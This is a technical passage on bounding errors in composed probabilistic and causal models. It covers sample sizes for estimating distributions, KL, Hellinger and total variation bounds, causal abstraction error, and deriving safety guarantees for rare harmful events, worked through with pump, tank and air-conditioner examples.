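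Current work on partial Markov categories does not yet provide distances for this setting. *Order in Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and colleagues, 2025) instead puts an order on partial maps and uses it to prove that, under suitable assumptions, updating on evidence makes that evidence more probable. *Partializations of Markov categories* (Shah Mohammed, 2025) shows that conditionals carry over to maps defined only on some inputs, which compose differently from subdistributions.

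## Measuring the error of each part

The bounds so far assume that the component errors are known. When both maps are defined explicitly, as P and Q are, a short calculation gives the error. More often, the reference is a physical machine, and the engineer has to estimate its behaviour from observations.

### Learning one distribution

Suppose an engineer observes n independent steps from the same input, each with k possible outcomes, and uses the observed frequencies as the model. *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) shows that n must be of order (k + ln(1/δ))/ε² for the total variation error to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

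One of the proofs checks every event. For a single event, Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). There are 2^k events, so the chance that any of them is off by this much is at most 2^k e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

n = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²).

For three outcomes, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is about 25,400 observations. Halving the error would take four times as many.

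The formula assumes nothing about the distribution, so it often overestimates how many observations are needed. A pump that starts OK rarely degrades, so about 750 observations would usually be enough for an error of at most 0.01. The engineer can't rely on that in advance, but can calculate a tighter confidence interval after collecting the data.

*Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) notes that no sample size works for every distribution when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Canonne also covers the Kolmogorov distance, a weaker distance that can still be measured. It compares only events of the form "the level is at most t". About 18,400 readings of a tank are enough to estimate the probabilities of all such events to within 0.01 at once, with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of levels.

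### Covering every input

Measuring the worst-case distance between two maps requires an estimate like this at every input. For 95% confidence that all three of the pump's columns are right, the formula gives about 30,900 observations per column.

An engineer who can only watch the pump has to wait for the rare states. Suppose the plant replaces every failed pump with an OK one at the next step. The pump is then OK 88% of the time and failed 0.6% of the time. The OK column has enough data after about 35,000 steps, but the failed column takes about 5.3 million. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space*, prove that this delay is unavoidable in general. For a chain with d states that keeps returning to all of them, the record must have length of order d/(ε²π), where π is the long-run frequency of the rarest state. Chains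 that move slowly between regions can require an even longer record.

A box with many input wires is harder to test. If it takes the states of ten pumps, each with three possible states, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible inputs, and testing them all to the same standard would take about 4.7 billion observations.

In practice, engineers assume that nearby inputs give similar outputs. If the reference and the model have Lipschitz constants L and L′, and their outputs at a tested input are within Kantorovich distance e, then their outputs at any input within r of the tested one are within e + (L + L′)r. If both constants are 1 and a tank is tested at levels 2 cm apart, every level in between is within 1 cm of a tested one, so the error bound grows by at most 2 cm. The guarantee then depends on the reference's constant, which also needs evidence.

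The confidence level also has to hold for all the components together. Among 100 components with errors known at 95% confidence, about five of the stated errors could be wrong. Raising the confidence for each component to 99.95% restores 95% confidence for the whole set, and only increases the sample size for one three-outcome distribution from 25,400 to 48,400.

### Events never observed

A dangerous transition may not appear in the data at all. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons use what is now known as the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n cases, where n is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n.

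The exact limit is the value of π at which a clean record of n steps, with no direct jump from OK to failed, would have probability α, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, solve (1 − π)^n = α to get 1 − α^(1/n). After 1,000 clean steps, the limit is 0.0030. To lower it to 0.0001, the engineer needs about 30,000 clean steps.

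Adding up such limits can give a total much higher than necessary. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining these conservative limits makes the result even more conservative. Suppose ten components each survive 1,000 independent tests. Their separate limits add up to 0.03. But if the ten failure probabilities add up to s, the chance of no failure in any of the tests is at most e^(−1000s), so s is at most 0.003 with 95% confidence. The engineer should therefore calculate the limit for the sum directly.

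Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that conservative limits can also backfire when used as inputs to predictions or decisions. They prefer a full posterior distribution based on all available information. For a composed model, this suggests keeping the best estimate in the model and the upper limit in the error bound.

### Average error and the chain rule

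Average error is much easier to measure, because the inputs that affect it most are the ones that occur most often. For the pump with replacements, a model that is exact for OK and degraded pumps but completely wrong about failed ones has a worst-case error of 1 and an average error of 0.006. Perrone defines this kind of average for any divergence by drawing the input from a distribution p, keeping it, and comparing the two maps' joint distributions of input and output. The result measures how far the maps are from being equal with probability one under p.

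For KL divergence, the chain rule makes these averages add up exactly. A Bayesian network is a joint distribution for several variables in which each variable depends directly on a few others, called its parents, with no cycles. In a string diagram, each variable is a box, and copied wires carry its value to the boxes that depend on it. If a reference F and a model G have the same network, then

D(F ‖ G) = Σ_v E_F[D(F_v ‖ G_v)],

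where F_v and G_v are the distributions of variable v given its parents, and E_F averages over the parents' values under the reference. To prove this, write each joint probability as a product with one factor for each variable. The logarithm of the ratio F/G is then a sum with one term for each variable, and averaging it under F gives the formula.

Pinsker's inequality converts the result into total variation:

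tv(F, G) ≤ √(D(F ‖ G)/2).

Suppose a model of a fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.51. The total variation error is 0.01 per flip, so adding worst-case errors over 100 flips gives a bound of 1.0, the largest possible distance. The KL divergence is 0.00020 per flip and 0.020 over 100 flips, so Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of √0.010 = 0.10. The true distance is about 0.080, and the event that best separates the two coins is "at least 51 heads".

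The KL bound is close because it accounts for the noise. Over 100 flips, the model predicts one extra head on average, but the number of heads has a standard deviation of 5, so the extra head is hard to notice. The expected difference grows in proportion to the number of flips, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 10,000 flips, the distance is 0.68 and the KL bound has reached 1.

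The pump benefits less. In a 100-step run that starts in OK, the reference P takes an average of 69.0 steps from OK, each with a divergence of 0.00194, and 8.7 steps from degraded, each with a divergence of 0.00094. The total divergence is 0.142.

| Bound after 100 steps | Coin | Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of worst-case errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 − (1 − ε)^100 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| KL and Pinsker | 0.100 | 0.267 |
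| True distance | 0.080 | 0.176 (final state) |

Over two steps, the KL bound for the pump is 0.044, more than twice the 0.02 from simple addition. It becomes the smaller of the two only after about ten steps. The KL divergence from a small error also depends on how rare the outcome is. An error of 0.01 in a probability of 0.02 gives almost ten times the divergence of the same error in a probability of 0.50.

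Rare outcomes also make the divergence hard to measure. If probabilities are estimated from observed frequencies, an outcome that did not occur gets probability zero, and the divergence is infinite if that outcome can occur. Canonne notes that no finite sample rules this out without strong assumptions. Adding a constant to each count avoids the zeros. For example, if 1,000 steps from OK include no direct failure, adding 1 to each of the three counts gives a failure probability of 1/1,003.

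### Comparing small groups of variables

The Hellinger distance H, defined by H²(p, q) = 1 − Σ_x √(p(x)q(x)), is always finite and still gives a square-root bound. Daskalakis and Pan (2016), in *Square Hellinger Subadditivity for Bayesian Networks and its Applications to Identity Testing*, prove that for two Bayesian networks with the same graph, H² between the whole networks is at most the sum of H² over the groups formed by each variable and its parents. Total variation distance is at most √2 H. For the coin, this bound is also 0.10.

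For a chain X → Y → Z, the proof replaces the geometric mean of the two probabilities of each pair (x, y) with their arithmetic mean. This changes the H² of the whole chain by at most the H² of the group (X, Y), and the remaining term is at most the H² of the group (Y, Z). Repeating the argument covers larger networks.

These groups are convenient because an engineer can count their joint frequencies directly from a log, without conditioning on rare values of the parents. However, an error early in the network also changes the distributions of later groups, so the sum may count it several times. Daskalakis and Pan give a similar bound for total variation itself, but it adds distances instead of their squares, so it lacks the square-root growth.

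### When a planner chooses the inputs

A bound on average error applies to the distribution of inputs used to compute the average, which is enough for forecasting if the policy stays the same. If a planner visits each input at most C times as often as it appears in the test data, the planner's average error is at most C times as large. With C = 1,000, an average error of 0.001 gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative if errors can't exceed 1.

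The planners' bias towards over-optimistic predictions that Wang and colleagues warned about can arise even when the only errors are sampling noise. Suppose a valve has 1,000 settings, each of which causes a pressure surge with probability 0.05, and an engineer tests every setting 100 times. The chance of seeing no surge at a given setting is 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, so about six settings will show no surges. A planner that minimises predicted risk will choose one of these and predict that it never causes a surge.

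The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03 for the chosen setting, below the true 0.05. The rule is valid for a setting chosen in advance, but the planner chose this one because of its clean record. A limit that holds for all 1,000 settings at once, with 95% confidence, is 0.094, which is above the true value. Alternatively, testing the chosen setting another 100 times would reveal at least one surge with probability 0.994. If the planner then switches to a different setting, that setting also needs new tests.

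### Wrong wiring

All these methods assume that the model has the right diagram. Suppose two pumps each stop with probability 0.02 during a storm. Half of this risk comes from a shared power supply, which fails with probability 0.01 and stops both. The model leaves out the supply and treats the pumps as independent.

| Outcome | Reference | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0.0101 | 0.0004 |
| Exactly one stops | 0.0198 | 0.0392 |
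| Neither stops | 0.9701 | 0.9604 |

Testing each pump separately reveals no error, because each stops with probability 0.02 in both columns. But the joint distributions are 0.0194 apart, and the model's probability that both pumps stop is 25 times too low. More data on each pump alone would not reveal this error, but would make the engineer more confident in the model.

The missing quantity is the mutual information, which Perrone defines as the divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals. Using KL divergence, it is 0.029 here. If a model treats two dependent parts as independent, its total KL divergence is the sum of the parts' own divergences plus their mutual information. Measuring the mutual information requires records of both pumps taken at the same time.

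Checking pairs is not enough in general. If two switches are on or off at random and a third is on exactly when the first two differ, any two of the switches are independent, but together they determine the third. Testing all the variables at once is rarely feasible. According to Daskalakis and Pan, checking whether n bits are uniformly random takes on the order of 2^(n/2)/ε² samples if nothing is known about their structure. For 100 bits, 2^(n/2) is about 10¹⁵.

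Some assumptions about structure make the problem manageable. Daskalakis and Pan show that if the reference and the model are both trees, where each variable has at most one parent, they can be compared using groups of at most six variables, even if the trees differ. A hidden cause with three or more observed effects usually breaks the tree assumption, because the observed variables need not form a tree once the cause is left out.

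Perrone remarks that when two diagrams have different wiring, each way of partly matching them still gives a bound. In the storm example, the engineer can draw a single box around both pumps and their power supply, and match it with a box around the model's two independent pumps. The error of this larger box is 0.0194, and the errors of the remaining boxes add to it as usual. The engineer has to measure the larger box as a unit, and if the wiring differs everywhere, the only match is the whole diagram.

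### Computing the distance directly

Calculating the distance between two models directly can be hard even when both are fully specified, which is a reason to add up component errors instead. The half-sum formula has one term for every joint outcome, or 2^n terms for n bits. Bhattacharyya, Meel and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* that calculating the distance exactly is #P-complete even when all the bits are independent, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

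Their proof uses two pairs of distributions whose distances differ by an amount proportional to the number of outcomes with probability exactly v. Computing the distances would therefore give the number of these outcomes, which is as hard as counting how many subsets of a list of numbers multiply to a given value. KL and Hellinger avoid this problem for independent bits because they can be calculated from each bit separately.

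Approximation to within a chosen percentage is sometimes much easier:

| Models to compare | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Independent bits | Exact distance #P-complete, efficient approximation |
| Bayesian networks with the same, nearly tree-like graph | Efficient approximation |
| Bayesian networks with up to two parents per variable | NP-hard even to decide whether the distance is 0 |
| Mixtures of independent distributions | Efficient approximation |
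| Hidden Markov models | No algorithm can always decide whether the distance exceeds a threshold |

Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2023) obtain the result for nearly tree-like graphs in *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* by reducing the approximation to calculating probabilities in a network with the same graph.

For mixtures, *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions* (2026) left open whether the running time could stay polynomial as the number of components grows. *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues, 2026) proved in September that it can, with the proof checked in Lean. The algorithm adds one variable at a time, each time replacing the growing list of partial outcomes with a short weighted list that preserves every sum that later steps could use. *On Deterministically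 Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (Fu, 2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that also handles mixtures of Markov chains, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of components.

Hidden Markov models produce visible outputs from states that the observer can't see. In *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, Kiefer (2018) proves the result in the table and that calculating the distance to a given number of binary digits is #P-hard. Kiefer also points out that a behavioural distance of the kind described earlier is never smaller than the total variation distance, and that a polynomial-time algorithm can calculate it.

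Simulation can provide a rougher answer. The total variation distance is the average of max(0, 1 − G(x)/F(x)) over outcomes x drawn from F, so about 18,400 simulated runs estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of variables. This can show how loose a derived bound is, but it can't replace the bound. Simulation requires a reference whose probabilities one can calculate, covers one starting input at a time, and can't distinguish a distance of one in a million from zero. A derived bound needs only the component errors, covers every input if those errors do, and takes one addition per box.

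## Replacing a detailed model by a coarser one

A coarser model has fewer states or variables than the model it replaces. We can measure the distance between the two only after specifying how their states or variables correspond.

A coarse pump model has two states, "working" and "failed", and a working pump fails with probability 0.01 per step. The detailed model is P. Translating from P to the coarse model is easy, because OK and degraded both count as working, but translating back requires choosing how to divide working pumps between those two states. Suppose that nine in ten working pumps are OK and the rest are degraded.

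There are two routes from "working" to a prediction. Applying the coarse model directly gives a failure probability of 0.01. Translating down, applying P and translating back up gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Drawn as arrows, the routes form a square, which commutes if they always agree. The abstraction error is the distance between the routes, which is 0.005 here in total variation. If every working pump were degraded, the second route would give 0.05 and the error would be 0.04, so the error also depends on the downward translation.

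### Translating between causal models

Rischel and Weichwald develop this idea for causal models, which predict the effects of interventions as well as what an observer would see. These predictions can differ. A high thermometer reading is evidence about the air conditioning, but not if someone caused it by holding a lighter next to the thermometer.

Their finite interventional causal models are Bayesian networks in which each variable has finitely many possible values. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and keeps the stochastic maps for the others unchanged. The result is a joint distribution over all the variables.

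A transformation from a detailed model M to a coarser model M′ has three parts:

- an assignment of each detailed variable to a coarse one, with every coarse variable receiving at least one;
- a measurement map, which calculates the value of each coarse variable from the detailed variables assigned to it;
- an intervention kernel, which turns each coarse intervention into a distribution over detailed ones.

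For example, total cholesterol combines two kinds of lipoprotein, and there are many ways to lower it. If doctors prescribe only a few diets with similar effects, the kernel contains only those diets and the error can be small. Adding diets with very different effects to the kernel makes the error large, because a single coarse prediction cannot match them all.

The error of the transformation is the largest distance between the two routes, over all interventions on the coarse variables. Rischel and Weichwald measure it with the Jensen–Shannon distance. For distributions p and q with equal mixture m = ½p + ½q, this is the square root of

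½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(q ‖ m),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The quantity under the root has a concrete meaning. Toss a fair coin and draw an outcome from p or q accordingly. The quantity is the average amount of information that the outcome gives about the coin. It is always finite, because m gives positive probability to everything that p or q allows.

### Why successive errors add

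If a modeller simplifies M to M′ with error e, and then M′ to M″ with error e′, the total error is at most e + e′. For any intervention, the prediction of M″ differs by at most e′ from the one obtained by translating the intervention to M′, predicting with M′, and measuring the result. Replacing the prediction of M′ with the corresponding route through M changes it by at most e, and the translation and measurement cannot enlarge this change. The bound then follows from the triangle inequality.

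The proof needs both the vertical inequality, for successive replacements, and the horizontal one, for maps before and after. The Jensen–Shannon distance satisfies the first because of the square root. For the second, Rischel and Weichwald argue that processing an outcome further cannot reveal more about the coin, and that if two maps receive the same random input, their outputs reveal on average no more about the coin than they would at the most revealing input. The proof also works for any other distance that satisfies both inequalities, including total variation.

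The Jensen–Shannon distance also limits the error in the probability of an event. Applying Pinsker's inequality to both halves of the formula shows that total variation is at most √2 times the Jensen–Shannon distance, if the distance is computed with natural logarithms. This bound can be loose. Starting from an OK pump, for example, P and Q are 0.023 apart in Jensen–Shannon distance, so the bound on the difference in event probabilities is 0.032, but the largest actual difference is 0.01.

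### The air conditioners in detail

The air-conditioner example showed that KL divergence fails the triangle inequality. In the reference model, the temperature takes values n from 1 to 100, with probabilities proportional to

- 1/n² if both air conditioners are set to 100;
- 1/n³ if only the first is set to 100;
- 1/100^n if the first has any other setting.

Without intervention, all the settings are equally likely and independent. Both simplifications keep every variable, so no translation is needed. They delete arrows from the graph and average out the deleted influences.

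With both air conditioners set to 100, the reference gives a temperature above 1 with probability 0.388. Without the second air conditioner's influence, the probability becomes 0.01 × 0.388 + 0.99 × 0.168 = 0.170. Without either influence, it is 0.01 × 0.170 + 0.99 × 0.010 = 0.012, the 1.2% mentioned earlier.

| Measure | First simplification | Second simplification | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
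| KL divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Total variation distance | 0.218 | 0.159 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| Kantorovich distance, in units of temperature | 1.794 | 0.365 | 2.159 | 2.159 |

Only the KL divergence for the combined simplification exceeds the sum of the divergences for the two separate ones. Under total variation and Kantorovich distance, the errors add up exactly because both simplifications move probability in the same direction, towards a temperature of 1.

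### A game against reality

All these errors are relative to a reference model. Rischel and Weichwald propose a two-player recognition game to estimate the error relative to the physical system.

1. The first player chooses an intervention and announces it.
2. The first player tosses a coin in secret. Depending on the result, they either carry out the intervention and measure the real system, or draw the measurements from the model.
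3. The second player sees the measurements and states a probability p that they are real.
4. The second player scores 1 + log₂ p if the measurements are real and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if they are not.

(The paper prints a minus sign before each logarithm, which would reward wrong answers.)

A player who always answers ½ scores zero, and no strategy does better on average if the model matches reality exactly. The best possible average score is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance between model and reality, using base-2 logarithms. If the air-conditioner reference were reality, a player with the best strategy would average 0.058 points per round against the first simplified model and 0.20 against the second.

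Because errors add, a modeller can bound a coarser model's score without new experiments. Suppose the best score against M is 0.01, the square of a distance of 0.1, and the transformation from M to M′ has error 0.05. The best score against M′ is then at most (0.1 + 0.05)² = 0.0225. The bound holds only if each intervention on M′ is carried out in the real system as the kernel specifies.

A low score from an actual player is weaker evidence, because the model may be good or the player may just have failed to spot the difference. The first player also has to find the interventions where the model is worst.

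### Do outcomes need a metric?

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines error using a metric on outcomes, which the modeller chooses to suit the application. For example, a researcher who cares about people's heights but not their gender can give errors in gender a weight of zero.

Rischel and Weichwald want to avoid this choice. They add that a modeller who knows the task well enough to choose a metric does not need one, and can instead check whether the model recommends good actions for that task.

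The table supports both sides. The second simplification is slightly worse than the first by Jensen–Shannon distance, but the first is almost five times worse when measured in units of temperature, because it removes most of the chance of very high temperatures. An engineer worried about overheating would want to know this, and no distance that ignores the temperature scale can show it. But a world model may have to be used with many specifications, some of them written after the model is built. Checking recommended actions for one task, or using a metric designed for it, does not cover the others. Total variation is then a reasonable default because it covers every event, though it treats harmless errors as severely as serious ones.

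With a metric, the order of abstraction and approximation also matters. Beckers and colleagues prove that an exact abstraction followed by an approximation with error α has error at most α. If the approximation comes first, the bound is kα, where k is the largest factor by which the measurement map stretches differences between the two detailed models' predictions. Suppose a detailed model of a tank gives a level that is wrong by 0.01 m, and the coarse model records only "low" or "high", which are at distance 1. Near the boundary between them, the 0.01 m error becomes an error of 1, so k is 100 per metre. For total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance, the bound has no such factor.

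The two papers agree that a coarse intervention needs a distribution over the detailed interventions that could implement it. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. One could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost never do so. If we judged coarse models by the worst case over every conceivable implementation, we would reject nearly all of them.

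### From one step to many

Choosing realistic implementations can hide errors that appear later. Suppose operators put a pump into the "working" state only by installing a new one, so the intervention kernel sends "working" to OK. Under P, an OK pump cannot fail in a single step. A coarse model in which working pumps never fail therefore has a one-step abstraction error of zero, even though a new pump fails within 100 steps with probability 0.44 under P.

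The additive theorem concerns successive simplifications of a whole model, so it does not cover this case, where the modeller has placed one-step squares side by side. Each join translates the pump's state up to "working" and back down to OK, which changes every degraded pump to OK.

One remedy is to treat the entire 100-step run as a single causal model, so that its abstraction error includes the missing 0.44. Another is to start each comparison from the detailed state, as Beckers and colleagues do. One route applies P and then measures, while the other measures and then applies the coarse model. If the coarse failure probability is q, the two results differ by q when the pump starts OK and by |0.05 − q| when it starts degraded. The best choice is q = 0.025, which gives an error of 0.025.

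This error does add up over time. In a run of T steps, we can replace P with the coarse model one step at a time, starting from the last, and no replacement requires a translation downwards. For ten steps the bound is 0.25, and the true worst-case error is 0.19. However, the one-step error is much larger, because two states with very different prospects now share a label.

### Approximate simulation relations

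Control theorists face the same problem when they design a controller on a small model and use it on a large system. Girard and Pappas developed approximate simulation relations to address it. Such a relation pairs detailed states with coarse ones so that the outputs of paired states differ by at most ε. The relation also requires that, for every admissible input to one system, the other has a response that leaves the systems in paired states. By induction, their outputs then stay within ε of each other for input sequences of any length.

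Suppose a detailed and a coarse model of a room receive the same heating. At each step, 90% of any temperature gap between them remains, and effects that the coarse model omits add at most 0.1 °C. If the gap is at most 1 °C now, it is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1 °C at the next step. Pairing all temperatures within 1 °C of each other therefore gives a valid relation. This is the familiar bound ε/(1 − L), with ε = 0.1 °C and L = 0.9, but here the inputs can come from any controller, including a planner that searches for weaknesses in the model.

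In general, random disturbances have no such limit. Control theorists then use a stochastic simulation function, which assigns each pair of states a number that bounds the output gap and shrinks on average, apart from a small constant. If the omitted effects add 0.1 °C on average, the expected gap in the room stays at or below 1 °C. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the gap exceeds 5 °C at any given moment is at most 0.2. The probability that it exceeds 5 °C at least once during a long run can be higher.

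These functions can be built from parts. *Compositional Abstractions of Interconnected Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2017) gives small-gain conditions under which functions for the subsystems yield a bound for the whole network. It reduces four linked linear systems with 100 dimensions in total to a four-dimensional model. *Compositional Construction of Infinite Abstractions for Networks of Stochastic Control Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani, 2018) reduces three nonlinear systems from 222 dimensions to three. In that example, its condition does not limit the number of subsystems or how strongly they amplify signals. Both methods require equations for the detailed system, and the reductions work for particular classes of equations.

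### Where the coarse model is wrong

A single worst-case number does not show where a model fails. Myers (2023), in *Approximate Morphisms*, a proposal that grew out of discussions with Vanessa Kosoy and Owen Lynch, would keep that information. An approximate morphism is a map that need not satisfy the usual conditions, together with a measure of how badly it violates them. Myers makes this error a function of the starting point x. For maps f and then g, the requirement is

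error of the composite at x ≤ error of f at x + error of g at f(x).

The motivating case is a world split into an agent and its environment. Treating the two as independent may be wrong in general but accurate enough near the current state.

The coarse pump that never fails shows how local errors can improve on a worst-case bound. Its error is 0 when the detailed pump is OK or failed, and 0.05 when it is degraded. Over 100 steps, the worst-case bound is 100 × 0.05 = 5, which is useless. But a pump that starts OK spends an average of only 8.7 steps degraded under P. Counting the error only at those steps gives 8.7 × 0.05 ≈ 0.44, which is the exact error. This calculation requires knowing how often the *detailed* system visits each state, which a change of policy can alter.

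Myers's example for Markov processes measures local error by KL divergence, which does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The air-conditioner distributions are a counterexample, since 1.52 is greater than 0.22 + 0.39. Using total variation instead would fix the example, because it satisfies the inequality. Myers presents the proposal as a starting point, and it does not yet include a method for computing local errors in a large model.

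### Recent work on causal abstraction

Newer definitions let the modeller choose what the error covers. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines errors over a set of environments as well as over interventions. Its definition requires a metric on the coarse model's distributions, not on individual outcomes, so total variation would qualify. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) defines a separate error for each level of causal question, because a coarse model can be accurate for observations but not for interventions.

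A model can fit every observation and still mispredict the effect of an intervention, as in a test case from *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026). In the true system, x determines both m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2. In a wrong model, m causes y, with y = 1.5m + 0.5. The two agree on every observation. But if x = 1 and someone sets m to 0, the true y is still 5, while the wrong model predicts 0.5.

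Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty measures of model validity on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a predator–prey population and a microprocessor. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated valid coarse models from invalid ones, and only if the tests also changed the variables that the coarse model leaves out. In one case, two omitted switches affect the output only when they are in different positions, so a test that never changes them cannot detect their effect.

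Méloux and colleagues' own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, passed every test, often with about 30 sampled interventions. It can be estimated by sampling because it averages over interventions instead of taking the worst case. But exposing a model that is wrong for a fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p interventions. If p is one in a million, 30 interventions will almost certainly miss the error. Méloux and colleagues also give a bound for successive abstractions, under a compatibility assumption. Some such assumption is needed because an average error that is small over one distribution of interventions may be large over another.

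Merging similar states automatically can group states that are far apart. *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (Anwer, López-Rubio and colleagues, 2025) merges two states of a decision process whenever they are connected by a chain of steps that each cover a behavioural distance of at most ε, so two merged states can be more than ε apart. The paper states that a policy chosen on the merged model loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value, where γ is the discount factor.

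That bound is false. For example, suppose a valve is stuck at one of 101 positions, numbered i = 0 to 100. At each step an agent chooses between an action with reward i/100 and one with reward 1 − i/100, with discount factor γ = 0.5. Neighbouring positions are 0.02 apart, so with ε = 0.02 all 101 merge into one state, and the stated bound is 0.08. The best total discounted reward is 2 at both ends, but each end requires a different action. A policy that acts the same way at every position therefore falls at least 1 short of the best total at one of the ends. The two ends are 100 × 0.02 = 2 apart, the largest distance the triangle inequality allows. A sound method has to limit the distance between any two states it merges, not just between neighbours.

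## From component errors to a safety guarantee

Suppose a verifier has proved that harm has probability q in the model, and a regulator allows a probability of at most b. The bounds so far then support an argument that the reference system is safe, with six premises:

1. The model and the reference have the same wiring.
2. Every component's error has a known bound on all inputs that can occur.
3. Composition is nonexpansive for the chosen distance.
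4. The number of times the system uses each component has a known limit.
5. If two systems are close in this distance, their probabilities of harm are close too.
6. The verified margin, b − q, is larger than the total error.

Harm therefore has probability below b in the reference system. If the real system may differ from the reference, the margin must also cover that difference.

Any of the first four premises can fail. Testing each component separately doesn't reveal mistakes in how the model connects them, such as omitting a shared power supply. An average error measured on test data may not cover the inputs that a planner chooses. Bounding errors in the Kantorovich distance requires Lipschitz constants, and conditioning can enlarge even total variation errors. Over a long run, the additive bound can become vacuous.

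The last two premises are harder to satisfy than they look, because harm is usually rare.

### Small errors and rare events

The pump's two-step failure probabilities from OK, 0.0010 under the reference P and 0.0018 under the simplified Q, are tiny beside the additive error bound of 0.02. Adding the errors is not the main problem. A map within 0.01 of P can send an OK pump straight to failed with probability 0.01, and a degraded pump to failed with probability 0.06. Over two steps from OK, its probability of failure is

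0.01 + 0.97 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0209.

This is exactly P's failure probability of 0.0010 plus the sharper error bound of 0.0199. A modeller who knows only that each step is within 0.01 of P therefore can't rule out a failure probability of 0.0209.

A limit of 0.0015 leaves P a margin of 0.0005, so each step's error can be at most 0.00025, a fortieth of its present size. Limits on serious accidents require far smaller errors. Suppose the limit is one in a million over 1,000 steps. Even if the model's own risk is zero, the error per step can be at most one in a billion. By the rule of three, ruling out a transition of that probability with 95% confidence takes about three billion steps in which it never occurs, or 95 years at one step per second.

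### Bounding ratios instead of differences

For a reference map f and a model f′, let r be the largest value of f(y | x)/f′(y | x) over all inputs x and all outputs y that are possible under f. Every event is then at most r times as likely under f as under f′, so the bound on an event's probability under f is proportional to its probability under f′. The logarithm of r is the max-divergence from f to f′.

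Ratios multiply under composition. The probability of a path through the system is a product with one factor for each step, so the path's ratio is at most the product of the steps' ratios. Summing the probabilities of all paths that end in failure preserves this bound. Ratios also multiply when a modeller simplifies one model repeatedly, because f/f″ is f/f′ times f′/f″. The max-divergence, which is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, therefore satisfies both the horizontal and vertical inequalities.

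Now let P be the model and Q the truth. The largest one-step ratio of true to modelled probability is 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, for an OK pump that degrades, so the two-step ratio is at most 1.5² = 2.25. The true failure probability is then at most 2.25 × 0.0010 = 0.00225, about a ninth of the additive bound. The actual ratio is 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, because the pump can fail only by degrading (ratio 1.5) and then failing (ratio 0.06/0.05 = 1.2).

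The bound on the failure probability depends on which of P and Q is the model. If Q is the model and P is the truth, each entry of P is at most 1.012 times the matching entry of Q, and P's failure probability is at most 0.00184.

Even modest ratios grow large over long runs. A ratio of 1.5 per step compounds to nearly 1,000 after 17 steps. To keep the total ratio over 1,000 steps below 2.72, the ratio for each step must be at most about 1.001. A model with a risk of 3.6 × 10^(−7) could then be used to certify a limit of one in a million. But this still requires a lot of data, since estimating a transition probability of 0.02 to within a relative error of 0.1% takes about 200 million observations.

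Like the KL divergence, r is infinite if the model leaves out a possible transition. One remedy is to allow a small additive error η as well. Suppose that for every input x and event A,

f(A | x) ≤ r f′(A | x) + η.

If the model's risk over T steps is q, the reference's risk is then at most

r^T q + Tη.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Suppose the bound holds for the T steps that remain after the first, and let q(y) be the model's risk over those steps from state y. The reference's risk from y is then at most min(1, r^T q(y)) + Tη. The first term lies between 0 and 1, so its average over the reference's first step is at most r times its average over the model's first step, plus η. The reference's risk over T + 1 steps is therefore at most r^(T+1) times the model's risk, plus (T + 1)η.

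With r = 1.001, η = 10^(−10), q = 3 × 10^(−7) and 1,000 steps, the risk is at most 9.2 × 10^(−7), just inside the limit. The model's probabilities for the dangerous transitions it includes need only have the right order of magnitude and a small ratio error, but the dangerous transitions it omits must still have a total probability per step well under one in a billion.

### A margin around the unsafe region

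Under the Kantorovich distance, bounding the probability of an unsafe region requires a margin around it.

Let φ be the reference's distribution and ψ the model's, with W the Kantorovich distance between them. Let U be the unsafe region, and let U_δ contain every point less than δ away from it. Then

φ(U) ≤ ψ(U_δ) + W/δ.

The proof uses an optimal coupling of x drawn from φ and y drawn from ψ, so the average of d(x, y) is W. If x is unsafe, either y lies in U_δ or x and y are at least δ apart. By Markov's inequality, the second case has probability at most W/δ. The same argument works with the model and the reference swapped.

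The term W/δ can't be improved in general. Suppose the model always predicts a level exactly δ below the danger mark, and the reference gives the same level except with probability W/δ, when it gives the mark itself. The distance between them is then W, and the bound holds with equality.

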